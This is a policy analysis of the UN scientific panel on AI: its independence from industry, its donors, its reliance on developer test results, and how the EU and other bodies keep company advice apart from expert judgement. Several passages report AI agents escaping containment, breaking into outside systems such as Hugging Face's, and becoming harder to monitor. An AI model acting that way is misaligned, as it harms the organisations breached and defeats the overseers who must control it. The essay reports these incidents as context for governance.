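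In a short statement on scientific independence, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission". Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government "or other source", which would include an employer. UN regulations on experts' conduct and accountability also apply to them. The claim that neither the report nor the related documents deal with independence from industry at all therefore goes too far.

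The promise protects against a company that tells its employee what to write. It does little about an employee who needs no instruction because they already know which conclusions would hurt the company and may expect a promotion or bonus to depend on how well it does.

The critics' description of the funding is also accurate. The preliminary report names the four donors but doesn't give amounts or separate money from contributions in kind, so a reader can't tell whether the Omidyar Network Fund paid for a few flights or half the budget. The resolution requires contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", and whether the report meets this requirement is open to interpretation. A list of names arguably makes the contributions public, but it falls far short of full transparency.

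The resolution invited private firms to contribute, but the donor list included no AI companies as of July. Tucker and colleagues describe the Omidyar fund as rooted in technology wealth, and they would prefer donors to pay into a common pool so that no single donor's money supports a particular piece of work. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, disclosed that it has also received money from the Omidyar Network.

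### Evidence from developers

The most technical complaint is that the Panel's members distrust developers' safety tests but base their own claims about what AI can do on evidence from developers or organisations close to them.

This is only partly true of the headline figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation, is the source for the rise in the score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Neither organisation trains frontier models. A third set of scores comes from Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to developers, so the critics' phrase "developer-adjacent" fits it better. The chart of test results plots the "best published score" on each test without showing whether the developer or an outsider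 ran the test.

The report relies much more clearly on a developer in its account of hacking by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. The members describe a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg and a success rate of 83.1% on a test called CyberGym. They give no source beside any of the three, but all appear to come from Anthropic's own announcements. The members had a better source for the Firefox browser. Its maker, Mozilla, reported 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla was using Anthropic's model, but it was counting repairs to its own product and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in it.

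Some citations of company documents are harmless. The members cite the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to show that developers set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the policies themselves are the best evidence of that. The members are also careful in places, as when they attribute a figure for ChatGPT's users to OpenAI and add that no company publishes numbers that would allow a proper comparison.

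The preliminary report lacks a general method that explains when the Panel accepts a developer's result, when it looks for confirmation, and how much less weight it gives an unconfirmed result. Tucker and colleagues are right to ask for one. Labelling each test result with who ran the test would also help, and would take the members very little effort.

### Did employers influence the report?

The preliminary report mentions several members' employers or their products. It praises the benefits of open-source AI and names Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Sberbank's GigaChat among the models that drove its development. The source for GigaChat is a post on Sberbank's blog. The report's list of places where developers, governments and scientists already meet includes AI Journey, a conference that Sberbank organises.

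These mentions have more ordinary explanations than favours to colleagues. A survey of open models around the world would naturally include Russian ones, and the same sentence names a model from Yandex, a competitor of Sberbank. The passage also warns that nobody can recall an open model after its release and that people can then use it to write malicious software, a warning Meta and Alibaba are unlikely to have requested.

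In other parts, the members openly criticize the industry. They say powerful AI firms could capture their regulators and charge excessive prices. They also call for legal incentives to make companies build safer systems, and describe a 14-year-old boy's death after long conversations with a chatbot. But they consider regular, structured talks between frontier AI developers, governments and scientists "critical", and suggest the UN as a possible host. Companies would probably welcome that, though many people outside them want it too.

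The academics' influence is easier to trace. The report repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report*, whose lead author, Yoshua Bengio, co-chairs the Panel. It also cites research by other members, including Bernhard Schölkopf, Anna Korhonen and Sonia Livingstone, as a panel of leading researchers inevitably will. Tucker and colleagues note that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the most prominent members. They don't doubt these members' integrity, but they want to know how the Panel chose its priorities. A professor who has spent years arguing that AI is dangerous has a professional interest in that conclusion, and the resolution's disclosure rule covers professional as well as financial interests.

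Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the Panel for defining AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who design and train them. He traces this omission back through earlier definitions by the OECD and the European Union and worries that it will lead to policies that overlook developers' responsibility. The concern is reasonable, but elsewhere the Panel's members do assign responsibility. They point out that many decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and Salvaggio himself quotes their statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

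The preliminary report doesn't identify who drafted which passage. Its disclaimer, worded like the one in the Advisory Body's report, describes a "broad, but not unilateral" agreement that doesn't commit any member to every point. The Panel's members say their mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements. They do so for some subjects, such as economic forecasts, but don't record where they disagreed with one another. Readers therefore can't tell from the text whether the members softened a sentence to satisfy a company employee.

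### The UN's answer

The United Nations says in its FAQ that Panel members must disclose interests that could create a conflict and that they serve in their personal capacity. Both rules are meant to help keep the Panel's advice impartial. The UN also stresses that it chose members on merit. Several UN bodies reviewed the candidates before Guterres proposed the 40 names.

Disclosing conflicts of interest to UN officials is a reasonable safeguard, but it protects the Panel only if the officials act on it. They presumably read the declarations and could have rejected a candidate with an unacceptable conflict, but the UN hasn't explained what they look for or whether they have ever rejected anyone. Disclosure to officials also doesn't help readers decide how much to trust the Panel's text.

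The UN has publicly claimed more independence for the Panel than its safeguards ensure. In the press release that launched the preliminary report, the United Nations (2026) described the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". The members do represent only themselves, but at least four are not independent in the ordinary sense, because they work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. In the same release, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described the realities in the report as "independently verified". But the Panel's mandate is to summarise and analyse existing research, and the report describes meetings and scientific discussion but no tests by the Panel.

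A stronger argument, which the UN makes less often, is that its officials don't review or approve the findings, and that the UN University staff who helped with drafting answered to the Panel on substance. With 40 members and a broad consensus, four company employees would need many allies to change a conclusion. They could still influence a technical passage that few others had the knowledge to challenge, and publishing their interests would help most there.

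### What has changed since July

The Panel does not appear to have published a conflict-of-interest procedure since the July criticism, though it may have an internal one. The IPCC has had a written policy since 2011 (IPCC, 2024).

In September the argument moved from members' employers to the people who finance AI companies. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published by the British news outlet Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Members have a duty to disclose such ties as financial and professional interests, but the limit of two members per affiliation would not cover them, because a member can receive a grant from an AI company's backer without having worked for the company. If members had declared these ties and the UN had published the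 declarations, journalists would not have had to uncover them.

The Panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, drew more criticism. It covered an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticized the Panel for treating the incident mainly as a failure to align the model. They see it as an ordinary corporate failure of security and oversight, for which liability law already provides a remedy. They also still objected to the Panel's "structural opacity".

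The brief does mention both points. It attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and access, and discusses civil liability, though it identifies difficulties in proving causation and covering very large losses. The critics object to the brief's emphasis. Even if they are right, company employees are not the most likely cause, because OpenAI has nobody on the Panel and the focus on loss of control fits Bengio's published views at least as well as it fits any company's interests.

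Briefs like this make the need for a procedure more urgent. They get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as Oweke points out, and they can address one company's conduct within weeks of an incident. The Panel may eventually want to write one about Google, Meta or Microsoft. It would then have to decide, without a published rule, whether that company's employee may draft the text, comment on it or only answer questions.

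The co-chairs are well placed to write one. Bengio leads a non-profit AI safety organisation and Ressa is a journalist, so neither would be making rules for their own employer. The Panel's first full report is due in 2027. The General Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms that year, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. It could then require members' declarations to be public, as it already does for donations.

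## Designs that keep company advice apart from expert judgement

The UN let company employees join the Panel and relies mainly on disclosure to deal with their conflicts of interest. An alternative is to let companies give their views in one group and have a second group, with no company employees, reach the conclusions. Three Oxford researchers proposed this for the Panel while governments were still negotiating its terms. The European Union now does something similar under its AI Act, and so does the *International AI Safety Report*, the review of research on advanced AI that Yoshua Bengio chairs. These designs differ most in how they get the companies' knowledge to the people who write the conclusions.

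### The Oxford proposal

The zero draft of March 2025 provided for a committee of 20 experts and a separate advisory committee of 40 people, whom the General Assembly would elect to serve in their personal capacity. It gave companies no particular role. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended giving the 40 seats to states instead and adding separate councils for industry and civil society. The parts that matter most for companies are these:

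| Body | Members | Main task | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Council of states** | 40 states, which the General Assembly elects for three years | Approves the experts and the annual report | Three a year |
| **Expert committee** | 15 to 20 independent experts, for two years | Writes the annual report | Monthly |
| **Four working groups** | 15 to 20 specialists each | Write half-yearly reports on their own subjects | Bi-weekly |
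| **Industry council** | Large and small developers, and firms that build AI into products | Comments on the draft annual report | At least three a year |

The UN's office for digital technologies would screen candidates for the expert committee and recommend a list to the states. Once the states approved the list, the committee would appoint the working groups and combine their reports into one annual report. The industry council and a civil society council with the same rights would both see a working draft. The states would then vote. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40.

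Members of the expert committee could not work for a government or a private firm, or earn significant consulting fees from either. The rule covers the whole private sector, so it would exclude a chemist at a drug company as well as an engineer at OpenAI.

The design protects the text better from companies than from governments. Under this design, 27 states could rewrite a finding, whereas no government can change the Panel's findings. A company that failed to persuade the experts could still lobby the states. Morse and colleagues accept some political influence because they expect governments to give more attention to a report those governments have approved.

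### Three seats in each working group

The rules for the working groups are less strict than those for the expert committee. Each group could include up to three people with industry ties, if they had the right expertise. Three people would make up 15% of a group of 20 and 20% of a group of 15.

That is no lower than the companies' share of the Panel. Its four members from big American firms make up 10%, and the share rises to 15% or 20% depending on which smaller businesses are counted. The Oxford figure is also a ceiling, and the limit on company scientists may be lower still. In the proposal's summary, the three places are reserved for people with industry ties, but in the main text they cover people from industry "and/or civil society". Under the main text's wording, a group with two campaigners would have room for only one company scientist.

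The important difference is that company scientists on the Panel are full members and share responsibility for the whole report. Under the Oxford proposal, they could draft a section on, say, hacking by AI models, but a committee with no company employees would decide which parts of it to use in the annual report.

Company scientists would still have some power inside a working group, because it would decide by consensus and one of them could hold up a sentence. Morse and colleagues propose that each group report all credible positions, which would let the other members print the disputed finding beside the objection. A group could also publish its report as a preliminary draft before the expert committee had finished with it, and journalists would probably quote the draft without waiting for the final version.

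### Footnotes and former employees

The industry council could add a footnote to the annual report only if every member agreed. If the experts wrote that nobody can stop the misuse of a model once its developer has released it for anyone to download, a company that releases its models this way might want to object. A competitor that keeps its models closed would have little reason to support the objection and could block it alone.

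The rule prevents a company from using a UN report to advertise its own position. Under it, most footnotes would probably concern burdens that all the companies want to avoid, such as legal liability and compulsory accident reports, rather than subjects they disagree on, such as open release. Readers could at least see that the objection came from industry, which they can't when a company employee persuades fellow authors to soften a sentence.

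Former employees could join the expert committee. Morse and colleagues don't explain why, and they set no waiting period. Presumably they wanted people who know how a company trains and tests its models but no longer depend on it for a salary. Excluding everyone who had worked in the industry would also have ruled out many of the best-qualified candidates.

But people who leave a company can still have ties to it. Someone who left OpenAI last month may still own shares, have a duty of confidentiality and hope to work there again. Morse and colleagues would exclude people with "significant indirect ties" to industry, which might cover the shares, but their explanatory note mentions only jobs and consulting fees. A waiting period of a year or two would reduce the problem, but what these people know goes out of date quickly.

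The General Assembly adopted neither the council of states nor the industry council.

### A stricter line from civil society

Several members of the Global Digital Justice Forum, including IT for Change, Derechos Digitales and Media Monitoring Africa, wanted to exclude more people than the Oxford researchers did. In a joint response to a UN survey, they recommended barring "industry-backed actors" from the Panel but consulting the private sector under clearly defined terms, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. They also wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules and a funding model that stops donors from shaping the Panel's agenda.

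"Industry-backed" seems to cover more people than "employed". It could include a professor whose laboratory runs on a Google grant. The Oxford rule would allow that professor unless they also earned large consulting fees. The groups' reasoning supports the broad reading, because they see AI as inseparable from existing economic power. On that view, the companies' influence over research is one of the things the Panel should study.

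If companies take part only through consultation, the terms of that consultation are crucial. They could require a company to answer follow-up questions in public, or allow it to deliver a prepared statement and leave. The groups were right to ask for clear terms, but writing them is harder, and the EU has made more progress on this than the UN.

### The EU's two bodies

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts ("the EU panel") and an advisory forum for companies, campaigners, academics and others. The Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the members of both on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Both bodies advise the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, whereas the Panel informs governments and has no rules to enforce.

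The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the independence rule. During the term of office, an expert must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider" if the tie could affect the expert's independence, impartiality or objectivity. A "provider" is roughly an organisation that develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name. The condition about independence presumably spares experts whose only tie is a paid chatbot subscription.

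The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) left that condition out and applied the rule from the day of application, so a company scientist could not win a place first and resign afterwards. Under these terms, the Panel's four members from big American firms would all have been ineligible.

Candidates also had to declare their jobs, consulting work and unpaid posts over the previous five years, along with research funding that they or their institutions had received. The declaration covers interests that others might reasonably see as a problem, which are the "perceived" conflicts that were dropped from the UN's drafts. The Commission must publish the members' declarations and can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules. Its staff consider conflicts when they choose experts for a particular task, so the EU panel has something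 close to a recusal rule.

The EU panel has 60 members, most of whom work in academia, according to the European Commission. The rest work for public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës the vice-chair. Bengio serves on both this body and the Panel. Members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, which suggests that the EU, like the Oxford researchers, sees former employees as a way to bring in company experience.

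At least four-fifths of the members must also be nationals of EU member states or a few associated countries, although most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese.

### What the forum adds

The European Commission chose the advisory forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants. The EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three standards organisations have permanent places. The forum gives opinions when the Commission or the member states' AI Board asks for them.

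On 16 November 2026 the members of the AI Act Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Catarina Nunes Santos, of the Portuguese analytics firm Starkdata, represents the commercial side, and Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents the non-commercial side. Labelling the two sides openly is sensible, and the Global Commission has no similar arrangement. But the forum is a poor source of information about the newest models. Its members cover the whole Act and met only twice in its first six months. At the second meeting they discussed AI companions or AI agents in small groups. A company also has little reason to reveal unpublished test results in a room with dozens of competitors and critics.

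The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a member on the forum, worries about its balance. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), it counted 36 non-profit organisations among the 174 members, or 21%, and asked whether the forum might become another lobbying channel for AI businesses. The other 79% include academics and public bodies as well as companies. Forum members also do not write the scientific assessment, so the risk to it is smaller than if they did.

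ECNL's complaint about timing is harder to dismiss. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the forum's members. Meanwhile, it was working on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk AI without the structured advice the forum was meant to give, so the two-body design was not yet working.

### Indirect ties

An expert with no company contracts can still depend on company money. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission, that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. It argued that the Commission could not manage these conflicts of interest and had to avoid them. It said that experts with conflicts could join the forum if the Commission really needed them, but not the EU panel.

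ICCL also made a legal argument that a company can challenge a decision in court by showing that the experts behind it were not objectively impartial, as a drug company had done successfully that March. A regulator could therefore lose a case because of one badly chosen expert. The Panel doesn't face this risk because its findings aren't binding.

The final rules only partly meet ICCL's concern. They bar an expert who has a contract with OpenAI, but apparently not one whose university or research institute has the contract. The second expert would have to declare the institution's funding, so the public could see the tie, but ICCL wanted the Commission to exclude such experts.

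How strictly to limit experts' ties to companies depends on how many suitable experts would be left. ICCL quoted Jonathan Kanter, then the US government's chief competition lawyer, as saying that neutral academic experts were becoming rare in many fields. Yet ICCL also expected the Commission to have no trouble filling the EU panel, because public money supports the best academics. These claims can't both be entirely right. If company funding has spread as widely as ICCL fears, a ban on every indirect tie would exclude a good part of the field, including many people who have tested frontier models with a company's permission. It seems better to publish experts' ties and keep them away from work on their funders' models, although this depends on officials being willing to enforce the rules.

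### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, keeps companies separate from its writers without a law or a permanent industry council. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedure for the first edition, in which the chair chooses the writers and has the final say on the wording. Experts nominated by governments comment on drafts. If they still disagree with the nearly finished text, they can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

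For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe several layers of people around the text:

- **Writers.** A team of more than 30, including the chair, had "full discretion" over the content. They came mostly from universities, research institutes and think tanks, and none gave a frontier AI company as an employer.
- **Government nominees.** More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave technical feedback only.
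- **Senior advisers.** These were 24 prominent researchers and policy experts, among them Bernhard Schölkopf, who also sits on the Panel.
- **Outside reviewers.** They included 18 organisations from industry and about 30 from civil society.

The industry reviewers of this report included Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, which have nobody on the Panel. The companies' reviewers saw a consolidated draft at the same stage as the government nominees. They could correct mistakes, argue with the wording and point the writers to evidence they had missed. But they could not insist on a change, because the writers used feedback "where appropriate" and the procedure gave reviewers no right to a footnote.

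Suppose a reviewer from OpenAI thought the draft understated how well the company's safeguards worked. The reviewer could send test results, and the writers could check them, ask for more or ignore them. If the writers ignored the results, the company could only complain in public after publication. Oxford's industry council would have had slightly more power, since it could have attached a footnote if all its members agreed.

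The acknowledgements list the 18 organisations but not what any of them asked for, so readers can't tell whether a company's comments corrected an error or only softened the wording. The Advisory Body's and the Panel's reports have the same problem. Publishing the comments with the writers' replies would largely solve it, but could make some companies less candid.

The layers are not completely separate. In July 2025 Japan's nominee was Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, according to the UK government's list of advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. Under the original procedure Kitano, who had also sat on the Advisory Body, could have had a disagreement noted, a right that no company reviewer had. James Manyika of Google was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition, and the civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry. None of this gave a company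 control over the text, but a government nomination can put an executive in a stronger position than an invitation to the company would.

Direct contact with companies has the advantage of not going through their governments. The United States had a nominee on the July 2025 list, but Bengio and colleagues don't name it among the countries that contributed nominees in 2026. American companies still reviewed the draft. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members, so direct contact with American companies could be valuable to the Panel.

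### Would the experts fall behind?

The main objection to these designs is that they exclude the people who know the most. The objection has some force, because AI can change a lot between committee meetings. If Oxford's industry council met three times a year, at four-month intervals, the length of software tasks AI can complete would double between meetings on METR's fastest estimate. A former employee's knowledge goes out of date just as quickly.

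The 2026 Safety Report shows how quickly an expert assessment can become outdated. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That same month, Anthropic's staff first used Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found flaws in major operating systems.

But company employees don't necessarily make a report more current. Anthropic had reviewed the Safety Report's draft, and any reviewer who knew about the new model would still have needed the company's permission to mention it. Even with company employees on it, the Panel also seems to have relied on Anthropic's public announcements about that model. In both cases, what the experts could learn depended more on confidentiality than on whether company employees sat among them.

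An employee can offer judgement without breaking a confidence. Someone who tests models for a living may know that a popular test is easy to cheat on, or that a surprising score probably comes from a mistake in the set-up. Independent experts can get much of this by questioning the employee, then writing their conclusion after the employee has left. The World Health Organization's cancer agency does something similar with its "invited specialists".

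Asking companies for information works only if the experts know what to ask, which is a good reason to include former employees and people from organisations that test models independently. According to The Irish Times (2026), the Commission has hired METR and other outside specialists to help it spot signs that models are evading human oversight. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the EU panel's own members can also evaluate models for the Commission. Experts who can test a model directly depend much less on what its developer chooses to tell them.

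The EU panel also has formal ways to question companies. If three members ask, the chair may request a hearing with companies and other stakeholders, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. An expert in charge of a task can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if a third of the members (20 of the 60) support the request. The AI Office can refuse the request, and only the experts working on that task see the developer's answer.

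### The first questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Within months of the EU panel's appointment, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, and the experts held a special meeting on 9 October 2026. They then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to both companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

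This is good evidence that experts can question companies without having company employees on their panel. The request for every case is especially useful because it covers incidents the companies may never have made public. A company employee on the EU panel would have had to choose between helping to write that question and protecting their employer.

It is weaker evidence that the experts will stay up to date, because they asked after the incidents had made headlines, and the Commission has so far described the questions but no answers. Checking the answers will take staff, and the evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began in August, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first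 enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If it doesn't, the EU's right to ask may be weakest for unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

The UN has no comparable powers. The Panel can ask OpenAI the same questions, but OpenAI can decline to answer. Morse and colleagues thought that companies would share more if meetings were regular, which is plausible but untested. The Safety Report shows that companies will review a draft voluntarily, but they have more reason to correct a sentence that exaggerates their models' dangers than one that understates them. Hearing several competitors together would help a little, since one company may point out what another has left out.

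## Speaking without a vote at the UN Global Dialogue

Companies can send representatives to speak for them at the Dialogue, whereas company employees on the Panel may not speak for their employers. Neither companies nor governments vote at the Dialogue, because it doesn't negotiate or adopt anything. Two ambassadors write its summary. At the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, delegates heard from many businesses but very few frontier AI companies. In 2027 governments will negotiate a text among themselves, and companies will be able to influence it only from outside the negotiations.

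### How a company gets in

Nobody could attend the Dialogue purely as an individual, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The United Nations required a nomination letter on official letterhead from each private-sector participant, and the organisers reviewed every request. An OpenAI safety researcher who wanted to criticise the company in Geneva would have needed a nomination letter from OpenAI or another organisation.

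Individuals could also make written submissions. The United Nations received 1,532 submissions in total by the 30 April deadline. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that civil society sent the largest share and that more than half came from Asia and Africa. At least one question on the form limited answers to 300 words, which is enough to state a position but too short to report a set of test results.

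Trade associations used these routes on their members' behalf. CCIA (2026), which represents computer, internet and telecoms companies, spoke at an online consultation in March. In its written submission, CCIA asked for more attention to AI adoption and argued that governance should not hold back adoption in countries that are just starting out.

### How this differs from observer status

Observers normally keep their status from one meeting to the next. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business association, has been an observer at the UN General Assembly since 2016, but no AI company has that status. Access to the Dialogue is less secure, because the organisers set the registration rules for each session. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* warns organisations not to assume that a place at one session guarantees a place at the next.

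In other respects, companies were treated better than observers usually are. At many UN meetings, observers speak only after the states have finished, but in the Dialogue's safety session the co-chairs alternated between states and other organisations when calling speakers from the floor.

A company could also apply to co-chair one of the four thematic sessions with a government, which would give it influence over what the members discuss that an ordinary observer lacks. The United Nations invited senior representatives, including those from industry, to apply by 28 May. Co-chairs would contribute to the agenda and help run the discussion, according to CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit*.

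### Who spoke in Geneva

These were the co-chairs of the four sessions:

| Session | Government | Stakeholder co-chair |
|---|---|---|
| **AI opportunities and implications** | Gabon | Rashid Khan, co-founder of Yellow.ai |
| **Bridging AI divides** | Trinidad and Tobago | Jovan Kurbalija, DiploFoundation |
| **Safe, secure and trustworthy AI** | Costa Rica | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
| **Human rights** | Spain | Linda Bonyo, Lawyers Hub |

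Only Khan came from a company, Yellow.ai, which sells customer-service software. Finlay's organisation, the Partnership on AI, has closer ties to frontier AI. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook were among the companies that founded it in 2016, although it also works with universities and campaign groups. In her opening remarks, Finlay still called for stronger disclosure by private AI companies and for outsiders to verify what they disclose.

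In the copy of the programme in the Internet Society's *HYBRID 6-7 JUL 05:00 UTC*, Google was the only frontier AI company with a speaker listed under its own name on the first day. The 12 panellists in the session on opportunities included Yossi Matias, a Google vice president, and Jian Wang, a member of the Panel who was listed as the founder of Alibaba Cloud.

Two more company employees were on the programme as Panel members. Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind was among those presenting the Panel's report, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft was on a discussion panel about AI divides. As a Panel member, Barral could not speak for Google, though another Google employee could. The programme, like the Panel's report, did not name the two members' employers.

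Business associations could speak for companies that had no speaker of their own. Whitney Baird of the US Council for International Business was one of six speakers at the multistakeholder plenary on the first day, and Andrew Wilson of the International Chamber of Commerce spoke about AI divides.

Frontier AI companies were most obviously absent from the safety session on the second day. According to the UN's automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*, speakers included the Indian technology firm Infosys, the accountancy firm EY and a company that builds AI governance software. The co-chairs called on Mastercard, but nobody came forward. They called on no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any other frontier AI company. Some of those companies may have had staff in the audience, but the UN's FAQ doesn't name the organisations that attended.

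France's delegate told the session that companies were withdrawing AI models from the market because the models were too dangerous for anyone to use. The lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report* credited Anthropic's Mythos model with bringing cyber risks to everyone's attention. Anthropic had no speaker there to explain what it had found or how it had decided who could use the model.

In another session, Estonia's president, Alar Karis, spoke favourably of a version of AI that OpenAI and Google had made for his country's schools. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, he said it discusses a question with pupils instead of simply giving them the answer.

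### What the speakers gave governments

Some business speakers shared useful experience. Syed Ahmed of Infosys described trying to build an AI model that would translate one set of AI rules into another. The attempt failed because the same word can require different things in different sets of rules. He said that "transparency" in an international standard means that a model's decisions must be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. Ahmed concluded that regulators need to match the detailed requirements because agreeing on a list of terms won't be enough.

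The co-founder of the governance software company talked about the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to other software, which Anthropic published in 2024. Most of the industry adopted it within 18 months, but it at first lacked proper rules for checking whether an AI system was authorised to take an action, which developers had to add later. Regulators can use this kind of detail, and it came from someone who had worked with the problem. On the same day, in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a panellist who works with AI companies recommended federated computing, which lets hospitals help train a model without handing over their patients' data.

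Speakers also put their positions on record. Infosys complained about the cost of complying with different rules in every country. EY said that industry and the public both want AI systems to work as intended. Governments can compare such statements with what the companies later tell their regulators.

The format left little room to test what speakers said. Five panellists shared 25 minutes in the first safety panel, with three minutes for each main answer. The moderator, Virginia Dignum, had strict orders on timing and cut several of them off. Speakers from the floor gave prepared statements, and their microphones switched off when their time ran out. The least scripted exchange was probably the four minutes when the facilitators had everyone find a stranger and agree with them on one priority.

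In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions later complained that governments and other participants had few opportunities to engage with each other directly. More time for questions would help, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to answer. If Kenya's delegate had asked how often a company's unreleased models ignored instructions during testing, the company could have declined to answer, given a general reply or sent nobody to the session. By contrast, the EU's AI Office can send the company a formal request for information under the AI Act.

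Guterres's opening speech shows how much the UN depends on companies' goodwill, since he could ask them to act but could not require it. He called on every major AI company to publish the carbon, water and land footprint of its systems, and to run its data centres on renewable energy by 2030. He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would submit to independent oversight and test any AI system that children can use. Guterres said in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* that a few companies had taken first steps on the environmental request, and he invited the rest to go much further.

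Aneja, who spoke in the session on AI divides, and Gupta want the Dialogue to move on to mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits for frontier AI companies. They acknowledge that the UN has no legal authority to enforce such rules, so governments would have to adopt them first. They also suggest that the Dialogue help national regulators write disclosure rules, set conditions for government contracts and design systems for reporting incidents. This work could start sooner, and companies that ignore questions in Geneva may answer them to keep a government contract.

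### Who writes the summary

The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs, one of whom must represent a developing country and the other a developed country. The Co-Chairs choose the main topics and draft the summary. In 2026 they were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The United Nations describes the summary as the Co-Chairs' own observations and "not a negotiated outcome document", so neither Google nor France had a right to change its wording.

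López and Tammsaar identified four areas of emerging agreement. The first is that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit. The third is that human rights, especially children's safety, matter at every stage of AI's development and use. The fourth is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

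The companies' influence is hard to find in these points. On the first day of the Dialogue, business groups submitted a joint statement arguing that access to technology isn't enough without infrastructure, skills and governance, according to the ICC's *Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks to accelerate inclusive AI* (2026). The summary makes a similar point about capacity, but governments had been asking for the same thing. According to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the written submissions, while most other groups put safety first.

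Business speakers also wanted countries' rules to work together, as did Japan, Brazil and Ethiopia. The fourth point includes the phrase "inclusive and interoperable approaches" in the version published in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The four points include no request for companies to disclose anything, despite Finlay's appeal and similar demands from the civil society coalitions. A Co-Chair seeking agreement among 163 delegations will tend to leave out whatever divides them, so the omission doesn't show that companies kept disclosure out. At a follow-up meeting the next day or soon after, participants from civil society, universities and industry called for more openness about how the organisers shape the agenda and use submissions, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).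 The organisers could partly meet this request by publishing a short note on which submissions had affected the summary.

### Governments negotiate alone in 2027

The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The UN General Assembly also instructed the Dialogue's Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, to hold "intergovernmental consultations" to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These consultations matter more to companies than the meeting itself, and their result will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact.

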